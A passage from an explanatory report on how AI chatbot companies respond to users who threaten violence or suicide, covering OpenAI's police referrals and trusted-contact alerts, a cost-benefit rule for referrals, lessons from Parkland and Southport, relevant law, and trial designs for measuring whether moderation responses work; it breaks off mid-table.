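Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The Wall Street Journal had put the earlier rate at 15 to 30 a year. At the new rate, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, more than 25 times as many, although the two figures may not count the same things. Referrals are still very rare, at about one per quarter for every six million weekly ChatGPT users.

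OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and cites two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the accusation is true, but otherwise it led the authorities to detain an innocent man and keep him from his son.

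A case in Florida is better evidence that a referral can give police useful information. A 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that he described waiting outside her gym with flowers and shooting her if she refused to take him back, and that he told ChatGPT she did not know about the threats. ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing USA Today, reports that federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his messages in May. Officers checked that the woman was safe and learned that she had saved screenshots of harassing texts from him.

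Police arrested the man, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies in return for eight years' probation. He has to wear an ankle monitor for the first two years, stay away from the woman and not have any guns. OpenAI could not have done any of this by closing his account. Nobody knows whether he would have attacked her, but the texts gave officers evidence of danger that did not depend on interpreting a chat correctly.

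In the Florida case, the officers received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that the same thing happened in his client's case. The replies could show that a user was writing a story, or that the chatbot had encouraged him, so a company should normally include them in a referral.

According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), since July 2026 OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for temporary pauses. Parents can't read the teenager's conversations, so they may have to judge for themselves how worried to be.

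For adults, OpenAI introduced a voluntary feature in May, which it describes in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works like this:

1. The user names one other adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. Trained reviewers read the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
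4. If the reviewers are seriously concerned, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in. It gives the general reason but none of the chat.

The user has agreed to this in advance and gets a chance to call the friend first. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, conversations go to reviewers under this feature only after ChatGPT has told the user that the friend may be notified. The main weakness is that people have to sign up while they are well enough to think of it, and some have nobody to name. OpenAI's announcement cites the general benefits of social connection but no test of the feature.

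The trusted contact feature covers only suicide. For an adult who threatens someone else, the police are the only outside contact OpenAI describes. Its staff therefore have to choose between keeping the case inside the company and making the most drastic kind of referral.

### What can each receiver do?

The speeds and harms in this table are rough judgments, and they vary a lot from place to place.

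| Receiver | What they can do | How fast | Harm if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Visit, warn a target, seek a court order to remove guns, make an arrest | Within hours, if they treat it as urgent | A frightening visit, a criminal case or, rarely, a shooting |
| Parents | Talk to the teenager, lock up weapons, arrange care | As soon as they read the alert | Punishment, lost trust or violence at home |
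| Trusted contact | Call, visit, help the person find care | As soon as they read the message | Embarrassment, a strained friendship |
| Crisis service | Listen, help plan for safety, occasionally send rescuers | At once, if the person makes contact | Usually very little |
| Threat assessment team | Interview people, combine records, arrange counseling, follow up | Often days | Stigma, or suspension from school |

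A parent may be the only person who can lock the gun cabinet right away. But some parents are the reason a teenager is in distress, some are the intended victims, and others won't act. In Southport, England, where a 17-year-old killed three girls in 2024, an official inquiry found that the killer's parents had obstructed the agencies trying to help and failed to report their growing concerns, according to Mersey Reporter.

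Threat assessment teams, which many American schools use, can often understand a threat best because they can talk to the student, the teachers and the intended victim. An AI company may not know which school a user attends, so the police would often have to pass the case to the team. Most adults have no such team.

### A rule for deciding

Whether to refer a case depends on four quantities:

- **p** is the probability that the threat is real, meaning that the harm would happen without a referral.
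- **H** is the size of that harm.
- **e** is the chance that the receiver prevents it.
- **c** is the cost of referring someone who was not going to hurt anyone.

On average, a referral prevents p × e × H of harm. It also has a probability of 1 − p of being a mistake, so its average cost is (1 − p) × c. The referral is worthwhile when peH is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

> **refer when p > c / (eH + c)**

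Suppose the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral, so H = 1,000 and c = 1. If the receiver would prevent half of real attacks, the company should refer any case with a probability above 1/501, or about 0.2%. If the receiver would prevent one in a hundred, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. If the receiver would prevent none (e = 0), the threshold is 100%, so no case would qualify for referral.

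The threshold also depends heavily on how much harm a mistake does, which might be very little for a polite visit but is a great deal for 54 days in custody. This table shows the threshold for both kinds of mistake, keeping H at 1,000.

| Chance the receiver prevents the harm | Mild mistake (c = 1) | Severe mistake (c = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 33% |
| 1% | 9% | 83% |

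Review before referral matters for the same reason. In the earlier example of a very accurate detector, only about 0.1% of raw flags were correct, which is too low to justify a referral even in the most favorable case in the table. Of the flags that passed a good human review, nearly half were correct, which would justify a referral in every case except the last.

If a company could contact more than one outside party, it should compare them with each other as well as with doing nothing. Suppose contacting the police would prevent 20% of real attacks and do 10 units of harm per mistake, while contacting a friend would prevent 5% and do 1 unit of harm per mistake. Compared only with doing nothing, contacting the police is worthwhile once the probability of a real attack reaches 4.8%. But contacting the friend is worthwhile from about 2%, and remains the better choice until about 5.7%. A company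 without a mild option will either call the police too early or contact nobody about many moderately worrying cases.

The value of e should include only what the receiver adds to the company's own response. If a ban would already have stopped the person, calling the police prevents nothing further. The rule also assumes that referring a dangerous person does no harm. But a clumsy visit might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, in which case e could be negative.

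OpenAI's published test is whether a risk is imminent and credible. Credibility is close to p, but the rule has no separate term for imminence. An imminent threat is often more certain, which raises p, but it also leaves the receiver less time, which can lower e. Distant threats are usually vaguer, so it may be better to wait for more evidence, but this is a reason to require imminence only if the company hasn't banned the user. After a ban, it will probably never see that evidence.

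No company can fill in these numbers precisely, but a reviewer can still ask what the receiver would actually do. Including the answer in the calculation makes that question harder to overlook. There is evidence about e for several kinds of receiver, though most of it measures outcomes short of prevented harm.

### Do people use the help they are offered?

Many people in a crisis are not sure they will contact the services a website shows them. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, tested a way to make this more likely on Koko, an app where users help each other with emotional problems. Morris co-founded the company. In 2017, software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The app asked about half of them, chosen at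 random, how likely they were to use the services, and 22% of those asked answered "very likely".

The others in that half chose their reasons for not seeking help from a menu and read a short reply to each. For example, a person who feared a police visit could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. About 43% of the reluctant users said they did not want anyone to call the police.

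Hours later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had used a service. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group that got the extra step said yes, compared with 39.8% of the others (p = .02). Only 41% answered. If everyone who didn't answer had not used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. Both comparisons rely on self-reports, and neither measures whether anyone was safer afterwards.

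In a Dutch trial of a similar idea, messages tailored to a person's particular worry did not lead more people to click through to a helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues) studied people with severe suicidal thoughts who had said they were unlikely to contact a helpline. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who read a tailored message clicked through, compared with 35.7% of those who read general advice. However, the tailored group said they were more likely to make contact later.

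The trials' results may differ because of their comparison groups. The Dutch researchers asked everyone what was holding them back, while Koko asked only the treatment group. The question itself may have made people think again, with the tailored answers adding very little. The Dutch page also ended by letting everyone choose between leaving and going to the helpline. More than a third of the comparison group chose the helpline, while fewer than a tenth of people who took the site's ordinary self-test went on to its contact page. The trial's volunteers were a different group from the self-test users, but a prominent button may still have more effect than careful wording.

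It is harder to show that crisis lines then save lives. Gould (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, describes interviews with 155 users of a line for American veterans. Nearly 83% of the suicidal callers said the contact had helped stop them from killing themselves. That is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and its interviews necessarily excluded anyone who had died.

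### Threat assessment in schools

After a series of American school shootings in the 1990s, the FBI and the Secret Service studied the attackers. They found no profile that could pick out the few dangerous students, but nearly all the attackers had told somebody, usually another student, what they intended to do. *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2020) describes a procedure for schools based on that finding.

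A school team first interviews the student who made the threat, the intended victim, and other witnesses. If the student was joking or angry and can explain or apologize convincingly, the team treats the threat as "transient" and closes the case. Otherwise, it treats the threat as "substantive" and warns the intended victim and both sets of parents. If the threat involves killing or serious injury, a mental health professional also interviews the student, police look for signs of planning, and the team writes a safety plan. The team then stays in touch with the student and changes the plan if it isn't working.

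Cornell and colleagues tested the procedure in 40 schools, choosing half at random to receive the training a year before the others. Over that year, 201 students made threats. Those in the trained schools were about four times as likely as those in the other schools to receive counseling, two and a half times as likely to have a meeting with their parents, and about a third as likely to receive a long suspension. So training a team changes what happens after a threat, while the list did not change what most of Chicago's police commanders did. But the trial did not measure violence, and Cornell developed the procedure he was testing.

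Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, reviews what happens to students after an assessment. In two large studies, students attempted violence in about 10% of cases. Most of these attempts were far less serious than a school shooting. In one of the studies, students carried out 177 attacks, seven of which caused serious injury. The assessment teams' judgments were informative, since students attempted violence in about 30% of the cases rated very serious and 7 to 8% of those rated transient. These rates were measured after the teams intervened, so they don't show how many attacks the teams prevented.

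Police took legal action in fewer than 2% of cases, so a child referred to a school team is much less likely to end up with a criminal record than one reported directly to the police. Suspensions are more common, and Daviess calls the evidence on them mixed. A 2025 survey of 121 California high schools found no fall in suspensions where schools used threat assessment more.

Even a good team can fail if it doesn't follow up enough. Daviess describes a Colorado student whom a team had judged low risk despite his long history of threats. In 2013 he killed another student and himself. The team had written a plan for him but did not check on him enough.

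### Taking guns away

In about 20 American states, police can ask a judge to order a dangerous person's guns removed temporarily, often for up to a year, even if the person hasn't committed a crime. Many of these states also let relatives ask. An AI company usually can't request such an order, but its report could give police grounds to seek one.

The best evidence concerns suicide. Jeffrey Swanson of Duke University and colleagues (2017) studied 762 gun removals in Connecticut and estimated that they prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 removals. The researchers had no comparison group, so they counted the suicides that still occurred, by any method, and used the much higher death rate of attempts with guns to estimate how many more people would have died without the removals. The estimate depends on how often people would have used a gun in a suicide attempt if they had kept one.

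That estimate is p × e in the rule, the chance that the person was in real danger multiplied by the chance that the removal saved them. It is between 5% and 10%, which is very good for any response to a flag.

The evidence is much weaker for mass shootings. Garen Wintemute and colleagues (2019) described 21 Californian cases in which police or relatives had sought an order because someone seemed to be planning a mass shooting. None of the shootings had happened when the researchers wrote, but most people who make such threats never carry them out, so the orders may have prevented anywhere from none to all 21.

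### Warnings that went nowhere

On January 5, 2018, a woman who knew Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's national tip line. She described his guns, his wish to kill people and his disturbing posts, and said she feared he might attack a school. The tip line's staff closed the case, though the FBI later admitted that they should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami office. On February 14, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

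The tip was about as good as a reviewer could hope for. It named Cruz and the kind of target, came from someone who knew him, and arrived almost six weeks before the attack. Under the rule, p was high and H was enormous, but e was zero because the tip never reached anyone who could visit him. A few months earlier, the FBI had also received a report about a YouTube comment, posted under Cruz's name, about becoming a school shooter, and had closed that case without identifying him. Staff on the tip line found the old report during the January call but still closed the new one.

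The Southport killer's case is different because the right people did review it, but decided it was outside their remit. His schools referred him three times to Prevent, Britain's program for stopping people from becoming terrorists. The UK government told Parliament that the first referral came in December 2019, when he was 13. It mentioned that he had carried a knife and searched for school shootings online. The later referrals concerned searches about Libya, the London bombings and the Israel-Palestine conflict. Each time, officials decided not to refer him to Channel, the part of the program in which several agencies work together with a person.

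Thomas's *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* explains that Prevent did not take on the Southport attacker because officials judged that he was not susceptible to terrorist ideas. That judgment may have been accurate, since *Lessons for Prevent*, an official review by the lawyer David Anderson, notes that the court did not sentence him as a terrorist. But he was still dangerous, and the program's entry test concerned ideology. A separate review of his three referrals found enough risk for Prevent to have managed his case, and said that officials had closed it too early.

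Other agencies had chances too. In March 2022, police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them that he wanted to stab someone. They neither arrested him nor searched his home. Garden Court North Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report finds “catastrophic” failures by multiple agencies* quotes the inquiry's chair, Adrian Fulford, describing an "inappropriate merry-go-round of referrals" between agencies. *Southport Inquiry* (Arrowsmith, 2026) reports his conclusion that the attack "could have been - and should have been - prevented". A boy telling police that he wanted to stab someone was a clear warning at the time, even though it is easier to see afterwards that the attack should have been prevented.

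Both failures suggest that a company should find out who will receive its reports before it has to send one. It could ask the FBI or a national police force which team handles such reports, what that team will accept and whether it will confirm that an officer has the case. When it reports someone, it could also mention any earlier report about the same person, since the Southport referrals might have looked more serious together than they did one at a time.

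In a statement on the inquiry's 67 recommendations, the UK government said that officials had since reviewed the thresholds for Prevent, published updated guidance and strengthened oversight of repeat referrals. They also checked whether staff had handled similar past cases correctly.

### What does the law allow or require?

American law allows but does not require a company to report an emergency. Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code generally bars online services from giving the contents of users' messages to the government. It makes an exception when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Huxiu notes that the law sets no specific safety standard, so each company sets its own threshold for reporting.

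The thresholds for disclosure vary. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with police to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The emergency exception does not cover a threat to property alone, so Anthropic would need another legal ground to report one.

Police can also contact OpenAI first, through emergency requests for user data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows 10 such requests in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows 28 in the first half of 2026. These requests are separate from the 200 referrals, which OpenAI made on its own initiative.

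Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act does require reports from hosting services, which store information that users provide. If such a company learns something that makes it suspect a past, current or likely crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly tell the authorities in the country concerned. Suspicion is a lower standard than OpenAI's test, and the article doesn't require the danger to be imminent. But the Act imposes no general duty to monitor users, so a company that doesn't monitor them may not learn of anything it would have to report. Lawyers can also dispute whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosting.

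Canada's federal privacy law has an exception similar to the American one. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, a company may disclose personal information without consent, but it must afterwards tell the person whose information it disclosed. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, OpenAI promised looser referral criteria and direct police contact in a letter to a minister, but it could withdraw those promises.

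California and New York require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how often they make these referrals. Neither state's law requires a company to contact anyone else about a user who threatens violence.

### Should companies have to report more?

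The economic argument for a legal duty is that a company bears most of the burden of a referral and gets little of the benefit. It has to pay reviewers, and it risks angry users and bad publicity if it reports an innocent person. The people a referral saves are usually strangers who will never know about it. The company will therefore tend to report too little, at least until a disaster makes failing to report more damaging to it. A shared legal standard would also keep the safety of a user's neighbors from depending on which chatbot the user chose.

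One legal precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the 1976 case in which California's highest court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients seriously threaten. Another is the requirement that American companies report apparent child sexual abuse material. Supporters of a broader duty to report can reasonably ask why a company should have to report an illegal image but not a detailed plan to kill someone.

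Opponents of a legal duty to report argue that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and that most of these people are harmless. The woman arrested in Florida after Anthropic reported her said she used Claude as a diary. A legal duty would probably lead staff to read more private conversations and report more of them, because a company that reports too much faces little risk of a lawsuit. A narrower law could require reports only about threats that trained staff have already found, and protect companies that reasonably decided not to report. This would limit the intrusion but also give companies a reason to look less carefully.

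A broader duty could also make people hide their thoughts. Huxiu raises the worry that users who need help will censor themselves if they think someone is watching. Some evidence for this comes from therapy. Griffin Edwards (2014), an economist, compared American states before and after they adopted duties like the one in *Tarasoff*, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because the states could have differed in other ways, but a duty to warn can plausibly cause deaths as well as prevent them.

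Less may be lost when a chatbot user goes silent than when a therapist's patient does, because people have less reason to expect confidentiality from a technology company and a chatbot may be less able to talk someone out of violence. The total loss could still be large because the policy affects everyone who hears about it, including people the company would never have reported. This loss therefore belongs in c, but nobody can estimate it from one case.

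Police may also receive more reports than they can read. The FBI's tip line received about 1.5 million calls and online tips in 2017, the year before Parkland. The very accurate detector in the earlier example produced 900,000 flags from ChatGPT alone, and sending them all to the police would make good tips harder to find. As the number of reports rises, e falls for all of them. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter are far fewer than 900,000, which suggests that the company could refer somewhat more cases without overwhelming anyone, especially if it spread them among local forces.

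A clearinghouse could sort the reports first. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit, already reviews child abuse reports and sends them to the police, according to OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*. OpenAI alone sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. A similar body for violent threats could notice that two companies had reported the same person. But the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to tell which of the center's reports were urgent. Threats would be even harder to sort, because an abusive image is usually illegal in itself, while the same violent sentence can come from someone planning an attack or someone writing a novel.

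Referring someone in a mental health crisis to the police can be dangerous. About one in five people shot dead by American police since 2015 showed signs of mental illness, according to a Washington Post database. OpenAI has said that it does not refer self-harm cases to police, which is probably the right default where friends or crisis services can respond instead. Koko could also truthfully tell frightened users that crisis lines hardly ever send emergency services, but an AI company that often called the police about suicidal users could not offer similar reassurance.

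Not every case fits the policy's division neatly. The man in the Florida case planned to kill his ex-girlfriend and then himself. When someone else is in danger, the company has to protect that person as well as the user. It can tell the police that the user may be suicidal and ask for officers trained in mental health crises, if the local force has any.

The hardest objection to answer is that some governments would misuse the reports. A legal duty to report in one country makes it easier for another to demand the same, and a government that treats protest as terrorism could describe its critics as threats to public safety. OpenAI's Brazilian referral went through the FBI, which gives the FBI some control over what it passes on, but that is a weak safeguard for a user it knows nothing about. A company can limit reports to threats of physical violence and refuse to send them to authorities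 it expects to misuse them. But intended victims in those countries would then get no warning unless the company could reach them some other way.

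## How can a provider test whether its responses work?

A provider can test its responses by comparing similar accounts that it treated differently. Social media companies have run such tests on hundreds of thousands of users. By early December 2026, no AI company seemed to have published a test of how it responds to accounts it flags for misuse.

### Why a fall in violations can mean nothing

Counts of flags, bans and referrals would be the same whether or not the users involved went on to do harm. Looking at what those users did afterwards makes more sense, but a simple before-and-after comparison can be badly wrong.

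Suppose each of 100,000 users has a constant 10% chance of breaking a rule each week. In the first week, about 10,000 users break the rule, and the provider warns them. In the second week, about 1,000 of those 10,000 break it again. Violations in the warned group have fallen by 90%, although the warning did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People selected because they had an unusually bad week usually have a better one next. Some real users break rules more often than others, so the false improvement would be smaller than 90%, but it could still be large.

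Users leaving can also make a response appear to work when it hasn't. Suppose a company warns 1,000 users, of whom 800 break a rule once a month and 200 break it six times a month, for an average of two violations each. If the 200 frequent violators move to a rival chatbot and nobody else changes their behavior, the average among those who stay falls to one. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, reported departures separately when they studied a mass ban on Reddit. They found that 15.6% of the affected users left the site, while those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic.

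The effect of a punishment is also hard to separate from the effect of having just broken a rule, as *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) points out. Someone who has written an angry comment may calm down without a moderator's help. The researchers studied a Reddit debating community where moderators took varying lengths of time to remove comments. This let them compare users whose comments had already been removed with similar users whose comments were still up. Removal reduced immediate rule-breaking, but they found no evidence that it improved behavior in other ways.

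An AI company with a backlog of flags could make the same comparison, as long as its reviewers take cases in the order they arrive. If they read the most alarming cases first, the users who wait a long time will differ from those who don't.

The company should check that its response arrives before measuring any effect. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes a test with more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts linked to a parent. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alerts arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate then found that parental alerts did not consistently identify risky conversations and varied across four countries. A trial of these alerts could easily find no benefit because the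 alerts did not reach parents, much as the London trial of smoke alarms found none because people never installed them.

### Randomly assigning two acceptable responses

A randomized trial does not have to leave anyone without a response. If staff honestly don't know which of two responses is better, they can let chance decide. For users who have tried to write scam messages for the first time, a trial might work like this:

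1. Reviewers confirm that the account broke the rule, and take out any case serious enough for a ban or a referral.
2. Software randomly assigns each remaining account to a warning, or to the same warning plus a 24-hour pause.
3. Ninety days after the account regains full access, reviewers who don't know which response it received check whether it broke the rule again.
4. The company compares everyone assigned to one response with everyone assigned to the other, including people who left or never read the message.

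The last step matters because a pause might drive away the worst users. If the company dropped them from the analysis, the pause would seem to have reformed people who had only gone elsewhere. The company should also report how many users in each group left the service, because they count as having no further violations there.

The trial's main assumption is that the response to one account does not affect behavior on another. This fails if a fraudster with five accounts receives both responses, or if members of a fraud ring tell each other how the provider responded. A provider can reduce the problem by assigning the same response to all accounts it can link to one person or group. Staff can also spoil a trial by overriding the assigned response when they feel a user deserves something harsher.

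OpenAI could run a trial like this with the warnings about child sexual abuse material that it announced in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI will also remove the conversation and pause the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while keeping specialist support available. OpenAI took advice from Ó Ciardha and Scanlan, who conducted some of the largest studies of similar warnings on other services. The trial could compare two wordings, or a one-day pause with a three-day pause, without changing what OpenAI blocks or reports to the authorities.

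Other platforms have shown that such trials are practical. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, each with 100,000 users. The filtering made offensive content less visible but did not change how people behaved. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler response in a field experiment with seven large Reddit communities. They invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with an AI chatbot about it. OpenAI has also run a randomized trial with outside researchers, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, but it concerned users' emotional wellbeing, not misuse.

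A provider needs separate results for each type of misuse, because one trial cannot show whether a response works on every kind of user. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), which reviews earlier studies of moderation, notes that the same measure can have different effects on different users and at different times.

### Comparing accounts on either side of a threshold

Companies often act automatically when a score passes a threshold, which makes it possible to measure the effect of a response without an experiment, using the same regression discontinuity design as the Wisconsin dropout study. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng (who worked for Meta) and West (2022) applied this design to Facebook's rule against violence and incitement.

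Facebook's software gave each comment a score between 0 and 1. If a comment scored above one threshold, Facebook hid it from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. The researchers compared comments that scored just above and just below each threshold.

The researchers studied 412 million Facebook comments that American adults posted over three months in 2022. For each user, they took the first comment within five percentage points of a threshold, then counted how many of that person's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. The table shows the effect of deletion on people with no recent violations.

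| Days of follow-up | Reduction in violations per user (95% interval) | Reduction in all comments and posts per user (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.117 (0.084 to 0.151) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.0) |
| 14 | 0.144 (0.090 to 0.197) | 5.7 (2.2 to 9.3) |
| 21 | 0.196 (0.123 to 0.270) | 4.0 (−1.5 to 9.4) |
| 28 | 0.192 (0.092 to 0.291) | 2.0 (−6.1 to 10.1) |

Users just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 violations in the first week, so deletion cut violations by about half. After three or four weeks, the researchers could no longer detect a reduction in how much people posted. Deletion seems to have discouraged people from breaking the rule without driving them away.

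The effect on violations may have faded by the fourth week, although the researchers call it long-lasting. More than half of the cumulative four-week reduction had appeared by day 7, and the total reduction did not grow between days 21 and 28. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the effect faded. Deletion also worked on people with one recent violation, whom Facebook suspended from posting for a day. The researchers excluded the suspension from the follow-up period because people could not break the rules while suspended.

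Hiding a comment had no detectable effect. Over seven days, the estimate was 0.007 more violations per user, with an interval from 0.011 fewer to 0.026 more. Even a reduction of 0.011 violations would be about a tenth of the effect of deletion. Chicago's null result was far less informative, because its interval included both a large benefit and a large harm. Hiding may have failed because commenters did not notice it, whereas deletion came with a warning.

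Two checks support the method. The researchers repeated the analysis on users' behavior before the comment, which deletion could not have affected, and found no significant differences. They also found no unusual cluster of comments just under the threshold. Such a cluster would have suggested that people were adjusting their wording to stay below it.

The study's measure of success is weaker than its method because it relied on Facebook's own moderation to count later violations. A user who learned to disguise threats would have appeared to stop making them. The study also compared deleting comments with hiding them, rather than with taking no action, because Facebook hid comments just below the deletion threshold.

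Crossing a threshold does not always change the response. Facebook deleted some comments below the line after users reported them, and spared some above it. The researchers adjusted for this with a ratio:

> **effect of the response = change in the outcome at the threshold / change in the share receiving the response at the threshold**

Suppose an AI provider sends every account that scores 0.90 or more to a reviewer, who then restricts some of them. Reviewers restrict 45% of accounts just above the threshold, while other checks lead staff to restrict 5% of those just below it. If 18% of the accounts just above the threshold break the rule again, compared with 20% of those just below, the repeat rate is 2 percentage points lower above the threshold. Dividing this by the 40-point difference in restrictions gives an estimate that restricting an account lowers its chance of breaking the rule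 again by 5 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the threshold. If staff also monitor the higher-scoring accounts more closely, they will catch more of the later violations on those accounts, and the restriction will look less effective than it is. Users might also test prompts until they learn how to stay just under the threshold. Even if neither happens, the result applies only to borderline accounts. A provider that finds a restriction works at 0.90 still knows little about its effect at 0.99, where the accounts probably include those of the most dangerous people.

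### Introducing a response in stages

A company that wants everyone to have a new safeguard can introduce it in some places earlier than others, and use the places still waiting as a comparison. OpenAI could do this with the ended chats and account pauses it announced in October 2026. The steps would be:

1. Divide countries into several groups and choose their order at random.
2. Measure repeat violations in every group for a few months before anything changes.
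3. Switch the safeguard on in a new group every two months.
4. Compare the change in each new group with the change over the same weeks in the groups still waiting.

Suppose the share of accounts that break the rule again falls from 20% to 15% in the first group to get the safeguard, and from 18% to 16% in the groups still waiting for it. The estimated effect is a drop of 3 percentage points (5 minus 2), because repeat violations also fell by 2 points without the safeguard.

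The assumption is that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard. It fails if the company starts with the countries where misuse is worst, since an unusually bad period tends to end on its own. It also fails if a mass shooting leads many people in one country to ask about violence, or if users in the waiting groups read about the safeguard and change what they type. News events distorted Google's study of search warnings for about two weeks.

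Choosing the order at random helps, but the company still has only 14 countries to compare, even if they contain millions of accounts. One unusual country can shift the result, so the company should calculate its margin of error by country rather than by account. It could avoid much of this problem by introducing the safeguard to random groups of accounts within each country. Analysts also should not compare later groups with groups that already have the safeguard. If the benefit grows over time, the earlier groups will still be improving, which makes the safeguard look less effective in the later groups.

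### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Two reviewers can read similar conversations and reach different decisions. This is unfair to users, but it can help a provider measure the effects of a ban. Economists have used differences between judges in the same way to study the effects of bail and prison.

A provider would have to send each case to whichever reviewer is free, so that every reviewer gets a similar mix. Analysts then calculate each reviewer's ban rate and compare what happens to all the cases sent to stricter and more lenient reviewers. Suppose strict reviewers ban 60% of their cases and lenient ones ban 40%. Later, 5% of all the people sent to strict reviewers are caught misusing a partner company's service, compared with 6% of those sent to lenient ones. Dividing this 1-point difference by the 20-point difference in bans suggests that a ban lowers the chance of later misuse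 by 5 percentage points.

The estimate applies to people whose treatment depended on which reviewer read their case. Those are the borderline cases, like the first Tumbler Ridge account, where staff need the most guidance. The estimate doesn't cover someone who posted a target and a date, because every reviewer would ban that user.

The estimate is right only if the reviewers differ only in how readily they ban people. If strict reviewers also call the police more often, analysts can't tell which response made the difference. The method also assumes that a strict reviewer would ban everyone a lenient reviewer would, which is doubtful if one is stricter about threats and the other about fraud.

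Cases may also not be assigned to reviewers at random. Managers may give the hardest ones to specialists, or the night shift may see more people in crisis. The design also doesn't work when a dozen employees discuss a case together, as they did over Tumbler Ridge, because no single reviewer's strictness decides the outcome.

### How many accounts does a test need?

A test that is too small will often miss a real benefit. Statisticians usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the response has the effect they hope for, the test has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. For two groups of equal size, a good approximation is:

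> **accounts per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²**

Here p is the average of the two groups' outcome rates, and d is the difference between those rates. If a response cuts repeat violations from 20% to 16%, p is 0.18 and d is 0.04. The formula gives 16 × 0.18 × 0.82 / 0.0016, or about 1,500 accounts in each group.

| Effect of the response | Accounts needed per group |
|---|---|
| Cuts repeat violations from 20% to 16% | About 1,500 |
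| Cuts repeat violations from 20% to 18% | About 6,200 |
| Halves a harm that affects 1 in 500 | About 24,000 |
| Halves a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 | About 480,000 |
| Halves a harm that affects 1 in a million | About 48 million |

A large provider could probably find 3,000 first-time violators quickly, but it would struggle to find 960,000 flagged accounts for the 1-in-10,000 case. Even with that many accounts, it would expect only about 72 harms, 48 in one group and 24 in the other. No company could run a conventional trial to learn whether warnings prevent mass shootings.

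If staff deliver the response to only half the people assigned to it, the difference between the groups halves, and the trial needs roughly four times as many accounts. The indirect designs have the same problem. In the threshold example, crossing the line changed the response for 40% of accounts, so the study would need about six times as many accounts near the line as a trial with full delivery. In the reviewer example, where the decision changed for 20% of cases, it would need about 25 times as many.

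This is a serious limit because referrals are rare. At its recent rate, OpenAI would make about 800 a year. If it split them randomly between two ways of contacting the police, it could reliably detect a fall in the rate of some bad outcome from 20% to 12.5%, but not a fall to 16%. A smaller company would have to pool its cases with other companies or wait several years.

### Measuring something more common than the harm

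Serious harms are so rare that most tests will have to use proxy outcomes, as the REACH VET study did with suicide attempts. Each likely proxy can improve for reasons other than a drop in serious harm.

| Proxy outcome | How it can improve without less harm |
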